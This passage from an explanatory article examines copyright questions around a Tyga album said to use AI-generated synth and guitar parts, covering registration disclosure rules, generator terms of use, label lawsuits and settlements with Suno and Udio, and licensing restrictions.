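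An AI-generated backing could therefore reduce what Empire earns from uses of the music without the voice, such as samples and instrumental versions. Ordinary streaming income would be less affected. Spotify and Apple have announced no cut in payments for AI use, and none of the four services' policies addresses who owns the copyright in a synth line.

### What a registration would have to say

Copyright exists without registration, so Empire does not have to register the album. But the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing for infringement. A registration might therefore not appear until the label wants to sue someone for copying a song.

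Under the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, applicants for copyright registration must disclose AI-generated material, describe what the human authors contributed, and exclude any generated part that is more than trivial. A single generated drum hit might be trivial, but an eight-bar riff probably isn't. If Tyga's account is accurate, the applicant might claim the lyrics, music, vocals and arrangement, and exclude "synthesizer parts and guitar solos generated by AI".

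That sentence would be better evidence than his interviews, because the applicant certifies the form and can lose the registration by knowingly giving false information that matters. It might still be wrong, since the label could leave out a generated bass line in good faith if the producer had never mentioned it. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake of fact or law doesn't invalidate a registration.

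A lawsuit would probably reveal more than the form, because a defendant accused of copying a synth part could demand the session files and ask the producers under oath how they made the part.

### Terms of use, lawsuits and licences

Even if nobody owns a generated riff, Tyga's team may not have been free to release it. A generator's terms are a contract with the user, and they can forbid commercial use even when copyright law doesn't. Suno's terms, for example, have allowed commercial use only for songs made on a paid plan. If Tyga's team used Treblo, Treblo's terms would also apply. Treblo's chief executive raised no objection to the release in the comments that Gazetteer SF published.

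The lawsuits over training mainly affect the companies that make generators. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in 2024, alleging that the companies had trained their models on copyrighted recordings without consent. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that Warner has since settled with both companies and Universal has settled with Udio. Suno was still facing lawsuits in August, according to The Next Web.

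American courts disagree about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) contrasts a dispute over the legal research service Westlaw, in which the judge sent "hard" questions to an appeals court, with two California rulings from June 2025 that reached a different conclusion. None of these cases was about music.

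A more direct risk for an artist who releases a generated part is that it may closely copy an existing song. Imitating the general style of 1982 is legal, but using a melody that the program reproduced from a particular hit can infringe its copyright, even if nobody on the team recognised the tune. Unlike a producer who uses a sample, the team may not know whose permission to ask for.

Licences between AI music generators and record companies reduce the dispute over training but can bring new restrictions. Complete Music Update reports that the major labels want AI music platforms to be "walled gardens", where people can share generated tracks only inside the platform that made them. Udio disabled downloads in October 2025 when it settled with Universal. A producer who needs a guitar solo for a commercial album may be unable to export it from the program with the fewest licensing problems.
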